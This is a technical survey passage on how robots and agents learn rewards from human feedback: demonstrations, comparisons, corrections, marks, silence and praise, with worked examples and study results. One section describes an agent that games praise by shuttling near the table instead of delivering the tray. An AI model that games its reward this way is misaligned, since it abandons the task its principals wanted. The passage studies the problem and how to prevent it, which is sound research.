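In these tests, choosing the feedback well mattered at least as much as choosing the right kind. But the algorithm that chose it already knew the intended reward and could work out which feedback would reveal it, so its results show what an ideal teacher could achieve. A learning agent has to choose its questions while it is still unsure of the reward.

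### Letting the agent choose what to ask for

An agent can estimate how much it would learn from each kind of feedback before asking for it. Jeon and colleagues propose that it ask for the kind with the highest expected information gain,

gain = E[log₂(P(c | r) / Σ P(c | r′) · b(r′))],

where b is the agent's current belief about the reward, and the sum runs over all candidate rewards r′. The average, E, is over the rewards the agent considers possible and the choices c that a teacher with each reward might make. The fraction is large when a choice would be likely under one reward but unlikely overall.

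The value of feedback depends on what the agent already knows. In the tray example, a mark on the worst step was worth 0.26 bits on average, and a correction at step 2 was worth 0.33. Suppose the robot asks for a mark first, and the owner marks step 2. Asking her to mark the same run again would then be worth only 0.17 bits, while a correction at step 2 would be worth 0.39, more than at the start. This is because the main possibilities left after the mark are the rug and speed, and the correction is good at telling them apart.

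Jeon and colleagues tried a version of this in eight grid worlds, four for training and four for testing, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. In each of ten rounds, the agent asked for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to leave the smaller set of possible rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the set quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed it further. An agent that could use both did better than one with demonstrations alone and needed fewer rounds than one with comparisons alone. It usually asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later.

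Other researchers had already built that order into their methods by hand. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a robot starts from demonstrations and then asks the person to choose between runs. It picks one question at a time because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Each answer leaves less to learn, and in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the robot stops when another question is no longer worth asking.

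Expected gain is an average, so a question can score well even if some answers would be useless. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a more cautious rule: pick the feedback that would most reduce the agent's error in the worst case across the teacher's possible answers.

The agent can also choose which moments to ask about. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), after each run the agent asks for feedback only on the situations and actions it is least certain about. The teacher then judges moments the agent has selected, whereas with importance marks the teacher does the selecting. This saves the teacher from reviewing the whole run, but the agent will not ask about a mistaken action if it is confident the action was right.

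### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

People rarely demonstrate every part of a task equally well. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a bystander. The robot may then conclude, with some confidence, that the bystander doesn't matter. If it begins asking questions with that belief, it has to use the first few to correct the mistake.

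In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot avoids this by sorting the features first. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to identify features that the person controlled poorly, and a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. For relevant features that the person controlled poorly, it discards what it learned and starts again. The robot is then most uncertain about those features, so its rule for choosing informative questions picks runs that differ in them.

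The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them. It then interprets her answer using a separate β for each feature, set to zero for those it asked her to ignore. This works only if she does ignore them. If she picks a run because it keeps the mug upright, but the robot interprets her choice as a judgment about the distance to the bystander, it will learn the wrong thing from a sensible answer.

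In simulations, a robot arm received ten demonstrations before asking questions. When it could ask only a few, sorting the features improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, both the sorting and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when used alongside the other.

All of this assumes that the robot has the right list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested what happens when one is missing. 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. A robot given only two of the relevant features got worse with more answers, because it treated choices about the missing feature as evidence about the two it had. A more flexible method that learned its own features worked better in this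 case. When the robot had all the features, methods that relied on the list did at least as well as the flexible one.

### When the agent misjudges how reliable the teacher is

Jeon and colleagues found the order of demonstrations first and comparisons later in experiments with a teacher who never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues warn against using it as a general rule, since demonstrations lose their advantage when the teacher is unreliable. Controlling a robot arm with a joystick can be much harder than choosing between two videos, so the same person may need a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons.

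Even when the teacher is unreliable, comparisons are not always more informative than demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues constructed an example in which the reward depends on one of N features and the agent doesn't know which. A comparison can test only one feature, so it has a 1 in N chance of testing the right one. Comparisons are always more informative when N is 1, but when N is larger, the better choice can depend on how reliable the teacher is. In one version of the example, demonstrations became more informative once the teacher's reliability, β, rose above about 1.

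An agent that assumes the wrong β may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback, and may also draw the wrong conclusion from the feedback it gets. To separate these two effects, Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated agents the correct β for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both, or for neither.

In one test, the true reliability values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, but the uninformed agent assumed 1 for all three. Here it was especially important to use the correct values when choosing what to ask. An agent that did so asked for comparisons, and it did little harm if the agent then treated the answers as less reliable than they were.

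In another test, the true β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, while the uninformed agent assumed it was 10 for all three. The agent still chose its questions reasonably, asking mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable kind of feedback. But it trusted the answers far too much, so the correct β mattered more here for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

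In the study with seven people, estimating β helped most clearly when the agent could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001, against p = 0.02 for demonstrations alone). Because the study had so few people and one simple task, it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be elsewhere.

Estimating β can help even when the teacher's mistakes are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a teacher who undervalued later rewards and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. Assuming a β of 1 gave a regret of 0.37. Estimating β reduced this to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for an agent that knew exactly how the teacher was biased.

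But all these estimates relied on a known reward. A household robot isn't given its owner's preferences, so it can't easily distinguish her mistakes from unusual tastes. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how best to estimate β in this case.

### What the teacher's choice of feedback reveals

So far the agent has chosen which feedback to request, but often the teacher chooses what to give. If she could push the robot but switches it off instead, the robot can also learn from her choice not to push it.

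Jeon and colleagues treat this as another choice among options, made before the first. The teacher picks a kind of feedback, and then a particular piece of feedback of that kind. The probability that she picks kind i is

P(i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ · E[r | i]),

where E[r | i] is the reward she can expect from the robot's behaviour if she uses that kind. The separate parameter β₀ measures how reliably she picks the best kind. She might be good at choosing between a push and the off button but clumsy at pushing, or the other way round.

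They tested this in a grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every correction took the robot through lava, so switching it off was the best choice. A robot that considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad. In the other layout, a correction was the better choice. Since the person could have switched the robot off and didn't, the robot learned that reaching the goal was important. In both layouts, this robot ruled out more wrong rewards than one that considered only the feedback itself, and the benefit grew as β₀ increased.

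Inferring so much from which kind of feedback a person chooses is risky. When the simulated person picked a kind at random but the robot assumed she had a reason, the robot's beliefs were badly distorted and its regret was high. When she chose even moderately well, getting β₀ somewhat wrong distorted its beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues conclude that ignoring the choice is safer if a person seems to choose poorly.

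People also choose feedback for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward. An owner who calls out "there!" from the sofa may not want to get up and push the robot. Jeon and colleagues point out that the model could include the person's effort. The robot would then infer less when she avoids a tiring kind of feedback and more when she uses it.

### Does it help to combine several kinds?

The studies so far mostly used small worlds with a short list of features. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues trained neural networks to predict reward in ten larger simulations, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving. They generated six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a type of situation and action is, and comparisons between two such descriptions. Each network learned from about 10,000 examples of one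 kind, and a new agent then trained on the reward that network predicted.

With error-free feedback, the two kinds based on descriptions generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for this type of training. This is consistent with the result that comparisons are best in the limit, since 10,000 random pairs cover only a tiny part of what these robots can do. But it makes the limit a poor guide to practice, even with a large budget. Descriptions are also hard to collect from real people.

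Corrections and demonstrations used the same expert behaviour. The researchers put an expert agent in the situation where a weaker one had started and recorded up to 50 steps. For a correction, the network learned that the expert's run was better than the weaker agent's, whereas for a demonstration it learned only that the run was better than random behaviour. Each correction therefore replaced the whole segment and could differ from it in many ways at once, unlike a push on a robot's arm, which makes a small change at one point. This makes these corrections a weak test of what a precise correction can teach.

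Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. As the errors increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved much further from the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Rewards learned from demonstrations resembled the true reward less even without added errors, but errors affected them less. Moderate errors sometimes even improved the behaviour of agents trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors mostly affected pairs of similar quality, so the network paid more attention to clear differences.

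A learned reward that resembled the true reward did not reliably lead to good behaviour. In one simulation of a humanoid robot, agents came close to expert performance using rewards that matched the true reward poorly, while a four-legged robot did badly with a reward that matched it well. Measures of how accurately an agent has recovered the reward, such as the size of the feasible region, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will learn a complex skill.

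The researchers combined the kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of all six networks. One version gave more weight to the more confident networks. The combination matched the best single kind for a simulated running robot, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse.

In earlier trials with the running robot, Metz and colleagues had combined fewer kinds of feedback. Every pair that left out corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in those trials, and adding them to a combination tended to lower its score.

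## How can an agent misread a marked moment?

When an owner presses a button as her robot passes a vase, she may mean "good", "bad", or that the robot's choice here matters, whether or not it acted well this time. A robot that picks the wrong meaning can learn the opposite of what she wanted.

### Bad, good or important

Suppose the robot can pass the vase close and fast, close and slowly, or by a wide detour. The owner would score these options 0, 6 and 10, counting everything that follows from each choice. In reinforcement learning, such a score is called an action value, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. In an empty corridor, driving fast scores 10 and the two slower options score 9.

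Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, measured the importance of a situation as the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

The gap is 10 beside the vase and 1 in the corridor. Marking a moment as "this choice mattered" means that the gap is large, while "bad" and "good" describe the action the robot took.

Torrey and Taylor used the gap to decide when one program should advise another. The teacher, which had already learned to play Pac-Man, could give a beginner 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for moments with a large gap usually worked slightly better than giving it all at the start. For the more capable type of student, advice at important moments helped, but advice at the start had no significant effect. Students learned faster still when the teacher also waited until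 they were about to make a mistake, which can't be detected from the gap alone.

Whenever this teacher marked a moment, it also told the student which move to make. The results therefore show when advice helps most, but not how much a student could learn from being told only that a moment matters.

The gap may also differ from what a person means by importance, since one terrible option is enough to make it large. A robot carrying a tray of full glasses could drop them at any moment, so by this measure every step from the kitchen to the table is important. But no owner would hold the button down the whole way, presumably because she considers only what the robot might really do.

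Even if the robot interprets a mark correctly, the mark doesn't include the reason for it or the better action. After the robot passes someone too fast, "bad" doesn't specify whether it should slow down or keep more distance, and "important" doesn't specify whether it should change anything.

### Marks that arrive late or early

A robot may also attach the mark to the wrong moment. People typically give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it could act 6 to 24 more times before the feedback arrived. They credited each signal to the action six steps earlier. A household robot moving at one metre a second would travel 20 to 80 cm in that time and could already be past the vase. An owner who takes hold of the robot can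 also be late.

But shifting marks back in time makes the error worse if the owner was thinking ahead. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train a simulated robot to bake a cake. People could send the robot a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers described these messages as feedback and said that people could not tell the robot what to do.

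Many people still used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. Eight of the 18 attached fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used. In the clearest cases, 15 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had not yet done anything useful with these objects, so the reward could only be a hint to pick them up. The learning algorithm treated every hint as feedback on what had just happened, and many people stopped attaching rewards to objects when they saw that it made no difference.

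Thomaz and colleagues also found that 69.8% of rewards were positive on average. Most people favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was doing the task properly. Some participants thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped giving negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them. In either case, a mildly positive signal may mean "keep trying" and carry little information about the action.

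### Praise compared with what the agent usually does

The meaning of praise can also change as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched a dog behave in one of these ways for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route.

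On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had been watching a bad dog rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average. Those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those with a good dog gave it −10.8. Individual ratings varied widely, and the last two averages did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can praise or blame the same step, but not that their ratings follow an exact scale.

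The researchers propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average action value in that situation, weighted by how often the agent currently takes each action. With the scores given earlier for passing the vase, the advantage works out as follows.

| What the robot nearly always does | V(s) | Advantage of close and slow | Advantage of wide detour |
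|---|---|---|---|
| Close and fast | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Close and slow | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Wide detour | 10 | −4 | 0 |

An owner who gives feedback this way stops commenting on the detour once it is routine, even though the gap between the values of the best and worst actions is 10 in every row. V(s) lies between those two values, so the advantage can't be larger than the gap. Strong praise or blame is therefore evidence that a moment is important, but silence isn't evidence that it is unimportant.

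This changes how the agent should learn. An agent that treats feedback as reward has to add up all the feedback it expects later. If the feedback is an advantage, the teacher has already taken the later consequences into account, so the agent can adjust its policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues do this with an algorithm called COACH, which uses the rule

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

θ stands for the settings that determine the policy, α is the size of the adjustment and f is the feedback. π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in the settings that would raise this probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. The researchers show that if the feedback equals the advantage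 on average, the policy settles where no small change would improve it. A real teacher can only estimate the agent's policy by watching the agent, so her feedback will only roughly match the advantage.

"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" compares COACH with TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone that assumes each action has a fixed score and treats every piece of feedback as a sample of that score. A trainer used TAMER to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large one, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once more, and it moved forward. That single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the estimated score for staying still below the score for moving.

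With COACH, any praise strengthens the action. COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that required more elaborate training. But one of the researchers trained the robot, so the trial doesn't show how well untrained owners would do.

### What silence means

A robot that has received one mark has also received no marks for the rest of the run, and it may treat this as approval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that silence more often means the reverse. They classified 227 sessions in which people trained virtual agents with reward and punishment:

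- In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and stayed silent about wrong ones.
- In 93, the trainer usually responded to both.
- In six, the trainer usually punished wrong actions and stayed silent about correct ones.
- In three, the trainer rarely responded to either.

Their model of a trainer has three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action she considers correct, and with probability μ₋ after one she considers wrong. Then

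P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ and P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the trainer mostly gives rewards, so μ₊ is 0.1 and μ₋ is 0.9. Silence then has a probability of 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the agent thought the action equally likely to be correct or wrong, silence should lower its belief that the action was correct from 0.5 to 0.18. If the trainer mostly punishes, the same silence should raise that belief to 0.82. If the trainer responds equally often to correct and wrong actions, silence carries no information. Loftin and colleagues built algorithms that can work out a trainer's habits during training, and these needed less feedback than methods that treat feedback as a number to maximise.

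An agent that asks for a single mark can also mistake silence about the other steps for approval. In the earlier example with the tray, the owner marked step 2, which left the robot's belief at 0.57 for the rug and 0.35 for speed. That calculation already took her silence about step 3 into account. An owner who minded speed could mark only one of the two fast steps, so her silence about the other doesn't show that she approved of it. Suppose the robot counts this silence a second time, as approval, with a probability of 0.82 if the step was harmless and 0.18 if it was bad. Its belief in the rug rises to 0.86, and its belief in speed drops to 0.12. If she then says "same path, slowly", it ends up with 0.48 for each, when it should have had 0.76 for speed.

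Designers could tell people how the agent will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 people who judged recorded Pac-Man moves as correct or bad. On average, people stayed silent about 30% of the time. The researchers first collected judgments without mentioning silence, then told half the group that silence would count as approval and the other half that it would count as criticism.

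| Instruction about silence | Agent's average score, first board | Agent's average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 413 |
| Silence counts as criticism | 459 | 410 |
| Silence counts as approval | 447 | 371 |
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |

Neither instruction improved on leaving people to judge as they liked, and saying that silence meant approval made their feedback noticeably less useful.

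Silence can also mean that the owner's view has not changed. If she stops praising the detour because the robot now always takes it, the robot could mistake her silence for criticism and abandon the behaviour she wanted.

### What the agent shows its teacher

Where people give feedback also depends on what the agent shows them. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung, Knox and colleagues, 2013), 51 people trained an agent to play Tetris, a game of stacking falling blocks to complete lines. One group saw only the game. The second also saw a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the third also saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

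The group with the uncertainty chart gave 390% more feedback than the group with no chart, and the group with the performance chart gave 165% more. But the agents trained with the uncertainty chart cleared the fewest lines in later tests, averaging 645 per game, compared with 927 for agents trained without a chart and 1,242 for those trained with the performance chart. These differences in performance were not statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger that the charts changed how much feedback people gave.

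The charts changed where people gave feedback as well as how much. People who saw the performance chart concentrated on similar board positions, while those who saw the uncertainty chart responded to a much wider range, including positions where feedback probably taught the agent little. Li and colleagues suspect that people were trying to lower the uncertainty bar. The agent calculated its uncertainty from how closely the current position resembled ones that had already received feedback, so any feedback could shrink the bar, even if it was wrong.

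A light that glows when a household robot is unsure would probably have the same effect. The robot's owner might press the button because the light came on, even if nothing important was happening. The formula for pointing assumes that she picks a moment only for its reward, so the robot would learn too much from her choice unless it accounted for the light.

### When praise becomes something to collect

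The damage is greater if the agent treats praise as the goal. Suppose the robot is three steps from the dining table and the owner says "good" whenever the robot steps towards the table. The robot counts each "good" as a reward of 1 and each step back as a reward of 0. Its discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

Going straight to the table ends the run and is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The robot can get even more, 5.74, by taking two steps forward and then moving back and forth just short of the table, so it never delivers the tray.

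The loop is attractive only if the robot gives later rewards enough weight. One step from the table, finishing is worth 1, while stepping back and shuttling is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is larger when γ is above about 0.62. TAMER avoids the loop by considering only the feedback for its next action, which amounts to setting γ to zero. The owner could also prevent the loop by taking away a point for each step back, which would reduce the value of shuttling from the start to 0.53.

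People don't usually teach that way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person rated single steps by different dogs on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats. The researchers then added up each person's ratings for a six-step loop that led along the path, through the garden and back to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Most also understood that a dog would find such a loop worthwhile, with 92% saying that it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

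In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Its behaviour improved on a fixed schedule, and on the last day it walked the loop. The average total was lower, at +0.67, but 24 people still gave a positive total. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, later extended the training so that the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average total fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People gradually praised correct steps less, but they never stopped praising them.

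The strongest evidence comes from three further experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner actually responded to feedback. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct. People taught both types to stay on the path. They could usually get the second type to finish the task, but the reward maximisers tended to keep collecting praise on the path. Even when people could see this happening, they reduced their praise for intermediate steps no more than they did with the other learners. The same was true when the learner was a virtual child. People also had less success teaching learners that were better at maximising reward.

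Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was right, and expect the learner to understand this. People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. In experiments described in *Punishment* (2020), participants expected a punishment that carried a message but caused the recipient no loss to work as well as one that did cause a loss.

The remedy is for the agent to ask which behaviour the teacher must want, given the feedback she has chosen. If π\* is a policy she might be trying to teach and h is the history of actions and feedback, then

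P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) · Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*),

where the product runs over every piece of feedback fᵢ and the action aᵢ and situation sᵢ it followed. The agent then takes the action most likely to be correct. Praise for a step towards the table raises the probability that this step is right, but there is nothing to gain by stepping back to hear it again.

Cederborg and colleagues used a simple version of this in their Pac-Man experiments. If a teacher's judgments are correct with probability C, and she has praised an action Δ more times than she has criticised it, the probability that the action is good is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). They set C to 0.7, so one praise gives a probability of 0.70 and three give 0.93. The formula assumes that her mistakes are independent, but a teacher who misjudges a situation once may well misjudge it again.

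The same approach helps with spoken feedback. In *Learning rewards from linguistic feedback* (2021), a learner that considered why the teacher had chosen her words performed nearly as well as humans, while one that relied on the words' literal sentiment did worse.

An agent that takes praise to mean "this was the right step" can draw the wrong conclusion. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their ratings, 15 praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the theory predicts. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had correctly described the task beforehand. They may have been teaching the task in stages, or expecting the dog to understand that the path in general was allowed.

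The formula also leaves out how the agent was behaving when the teacher spoke. Suppose an owner praises ten slow passes by the vase because they are an improvement, then objects to the next five because she now expects a detour. With C at 0.7, the robot is 99.98% sure after the ten praises that passing slowly is right, and still 98.6% sure after the five objections. To interpret her earlier praise correctly, it would have to remember that it used to pass the vase at full speed.

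## What goes wrong when the teacher states what should have happened?

An owner who no longer wants the robot to pass slowly by the vase can push it onto the detour or tell it to go round, instead of criticising each slow pass until it stops making them. But her push may change things she meant to leave alone, and the route she suggests may not be a good one. The robot can also be wrong about which other routes she considered, or follow her instruction in places where she didn't mean it to apply.

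### A push changes more than one thing

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues set out how a robot arm can learn from a push while it is still moving. The robot first turns the push into a smooth bulge in its path, as in the earlier five-point example:

τ_new = τ_old + μA⁻¹u.

Here τ_old is the path the robot had planned, and u is the push, which is zero at every moment except the present one. The number μ sets the size of the bulge, and the matrix A sets its shape.

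The robot then compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights:

w ← w + α(Φ(τ_new) − Φ(τ_old)),

where α sets the size of the change. The researchers derive this rule from the assumption that the bent path is better than the planned one. The robot looks for weights that put the bent path as far ahead as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the weights it started with.

The robot treats every difference between the paths as deliberate, even accidental ones. Suppose a person pushes the arm down because it is carrying a mug of coffee too high. Her push raises closeness to the table by 0.4, but it also tips the mug, raising its tilt by 0.3. If α is 1, the robot raises its weight for closeness by 0.4 and its weight for tilt by 0.3, so it wrongly learns that she prefers the mug tilted.

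In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy that the later article includes, which is for the robot to learn about one feature at a time. If the person wanted to change only one weight, a perfect push would alter the path in the same way as replanning with that weight changed. The robot could therefore look for the weight that best explains her push. That calculation takes too long during a push, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the coffee example, it would learn about closeness to the table and ignore the tilt, and it could learn about another feature from the next push.

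The first test used a simulated person who wanted the mug nearer the table but also tended to pull it towards her own body. When the robot updated every weight, she had to correct it at 5.24 time steps on average, partly to undo what she had taught it by accident. Updating one weight at a time cut this to 3.56. When her pushes were exact, the robot behaved the same way under both rules.

The results with real people were less clear. Twelve people corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup. In one task the arm held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed everyone the path the arm should follow and explained which learning rule the robot was using. With two things to correct, the robot ended up with better weights when it learned one feature at a time. With only the height to correct, the final weights were about equally good overall,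 but the robot learned the right height significantly less well when it learned one feature at a time (p < 0.001).

This may be because some pushes tipped the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would have discarded the part of the push that the person meant. In both tasks, though, learning one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. It made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed.

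The remedy works when the intended change is also the largest one. If an owner pushes a robot away from the vase but mostly moves it off the rug, the robot will learn only about the rug. Updating every weight would at least have taught it something about the vase.

Some preferences can't be expressed by pushing the robot's arm. Ngui and colleagues give the example of keeping a cup away from a laptop when both are on a table. Moving the arm doesn't change the distance between them, so the person has to move one of the objects.

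### When the suggested action is a poor one

Even a clean correction can be bad advice. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, asked whether adding a proxy reward, a rough reward that a designer writes by hand, could make up for a teacher's mistakes. In one driving task, the proxy reward was minus one for a crash and zero otherwise.

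The agent shows the teacher short stretches of its behaviour. She can pick one moment and name a better action, or leave the stretch alone if she sees nothing wrong. The agent first trains on these corrections with the loss

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a\*),

where a\* is the teacher's action and Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value. The margin m(a) is zero for a\* and a fixed amount for every other action. Suppose a robot values driving fast past the vase at 5 and driving slowly at 4, its owner says "slowly", and the margin is 1. The loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2. It reaches zero once the slow pass is worth at least 1 more than any alternative.

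The agent then trains on the proxy reward and the corrections together, which spreads each correction's effect back to the situations that lead up to it. Where the teacher gave no correction, the agent uses the action it already prefers as a stand-in. This keeps its behaviour stable and reduces the number of corrections it needs.

Most of the teachers were other trained agents, and they labelled at most 1% of the steps. The table gives average scores for four Atari games with the larger of two sets of corrections. The proxy reward recorded only whether points went up or down, not by how much.

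| Game | Teacher | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |

In Seaquest, the agent that learned from both outperformed its teacher. But in a fifth game, Alien, an agent that only imitated the corrections did just as well.

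Jiang and colleagues then tested the method with worse teachers by replacing some of the corrections with random actions in the driving task, Boxing and Seaquest. The method still performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random, and when half were random, the agent could do significantly better than its teacher. The method also worked in most cases with weaker teachers, who were worse at choosing both when to correct the agent and which action to give.

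People gave 500 corrections in the driving task. The resulting agent drove slightly faster than one that only imitated the corrections, and it crashed in 22% of its runs, compared with 41% for the imitator. The trial was small, and a 22% crash rate is still too high to count as a success.

The researchers expect the combination to work because the teacher and the proxy reward will usually be wrong in different situations, but they don't yet have a theory of when this holds. Random errors are a fairly easy test because they are unrelated to the proxy's faults. But an owner who forgets about the vase when she writes the reward may well forget about it again when she corrects the robot.

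The margin loss also assumes more than the teacher said, because it ranks her action above every alternative. In the earlier example, the owner valued a fast pass by the vase at 0, a slow one at 6 and the detour at 10. If she sees the robot speeding and calls out "slowly", she is right, but the robot will also learn to prefer the slow pass to the detour. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, avoid this by treating a correction only as better than the behaviour it replaced. They point out that a correction may only be an acceptable recovery and may not show the robot how to avoid the problem in the first place.

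### When the robot is wrong about what she turned down

Suppose an owner thinks her robot has only two speeds, full and half, when it also has a crawl. She wants it to go as slowly as possible, so she says "half speed". The robot assumes that she knew about the crawl and that full speed was already out of the question, so it infers that she chose the faster of the two remaining options.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer slow or fast. If slower is better, full speed is worth −2, half speed −1 and a crawl 0. If faster is better, the values are reversed. With β at 1, the formula for choices gives these beliefs after she says "half speed".

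| Options the robot assumes she had | Belief that slower is better |
|---|---|
| Full, half (correct) | 0.73 |
| Half, crawl | 0.27 |
| Full, half, crawl | 0.50 |

With the wrong pair of options, the robot learns the opposite of what the teacher meant. This is a much bigger mistake than learning nothing, as it does with all three options.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that she likes bright wrapping and high prices.

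The researchers ran their tests on demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava and a goal, but the same formula applies to corrections. A simulated person picked the best run on her list, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different list. They measured regret, which here means how much less reward the robot earned than a robot with the right list. Negative regret means the wrong list helped.

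| Where the best option appears | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Some of her options are missing | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Has extra options | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Has extra options | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change how well the robot performed. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

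The researchers prove that the first two rows must cancel out. Suppose the person would give the same feedback whichever of two lists she had. If the robot loses some reward by mistaking the first list for the second, it gains the same amount by mistaking the second for the first. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero, though any one mistake can still do harm.

The disasters happened when the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. "Half speed", for example, was the worst option when the robot considered only half speed and a crawl. In another case, she chose between two bad runs and took the one that touched slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other bad run but included shorter runs with less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted to spend a long time in lava. Her choice can't be the worst on the list if the list includes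 all of her options and at least one of them is worse.

A list can also be wrong because of how people interpret a word. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only runs that finished at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The best run avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed she had considered this run and rejected it, so its estimate of what she wanted was very inaccurate.

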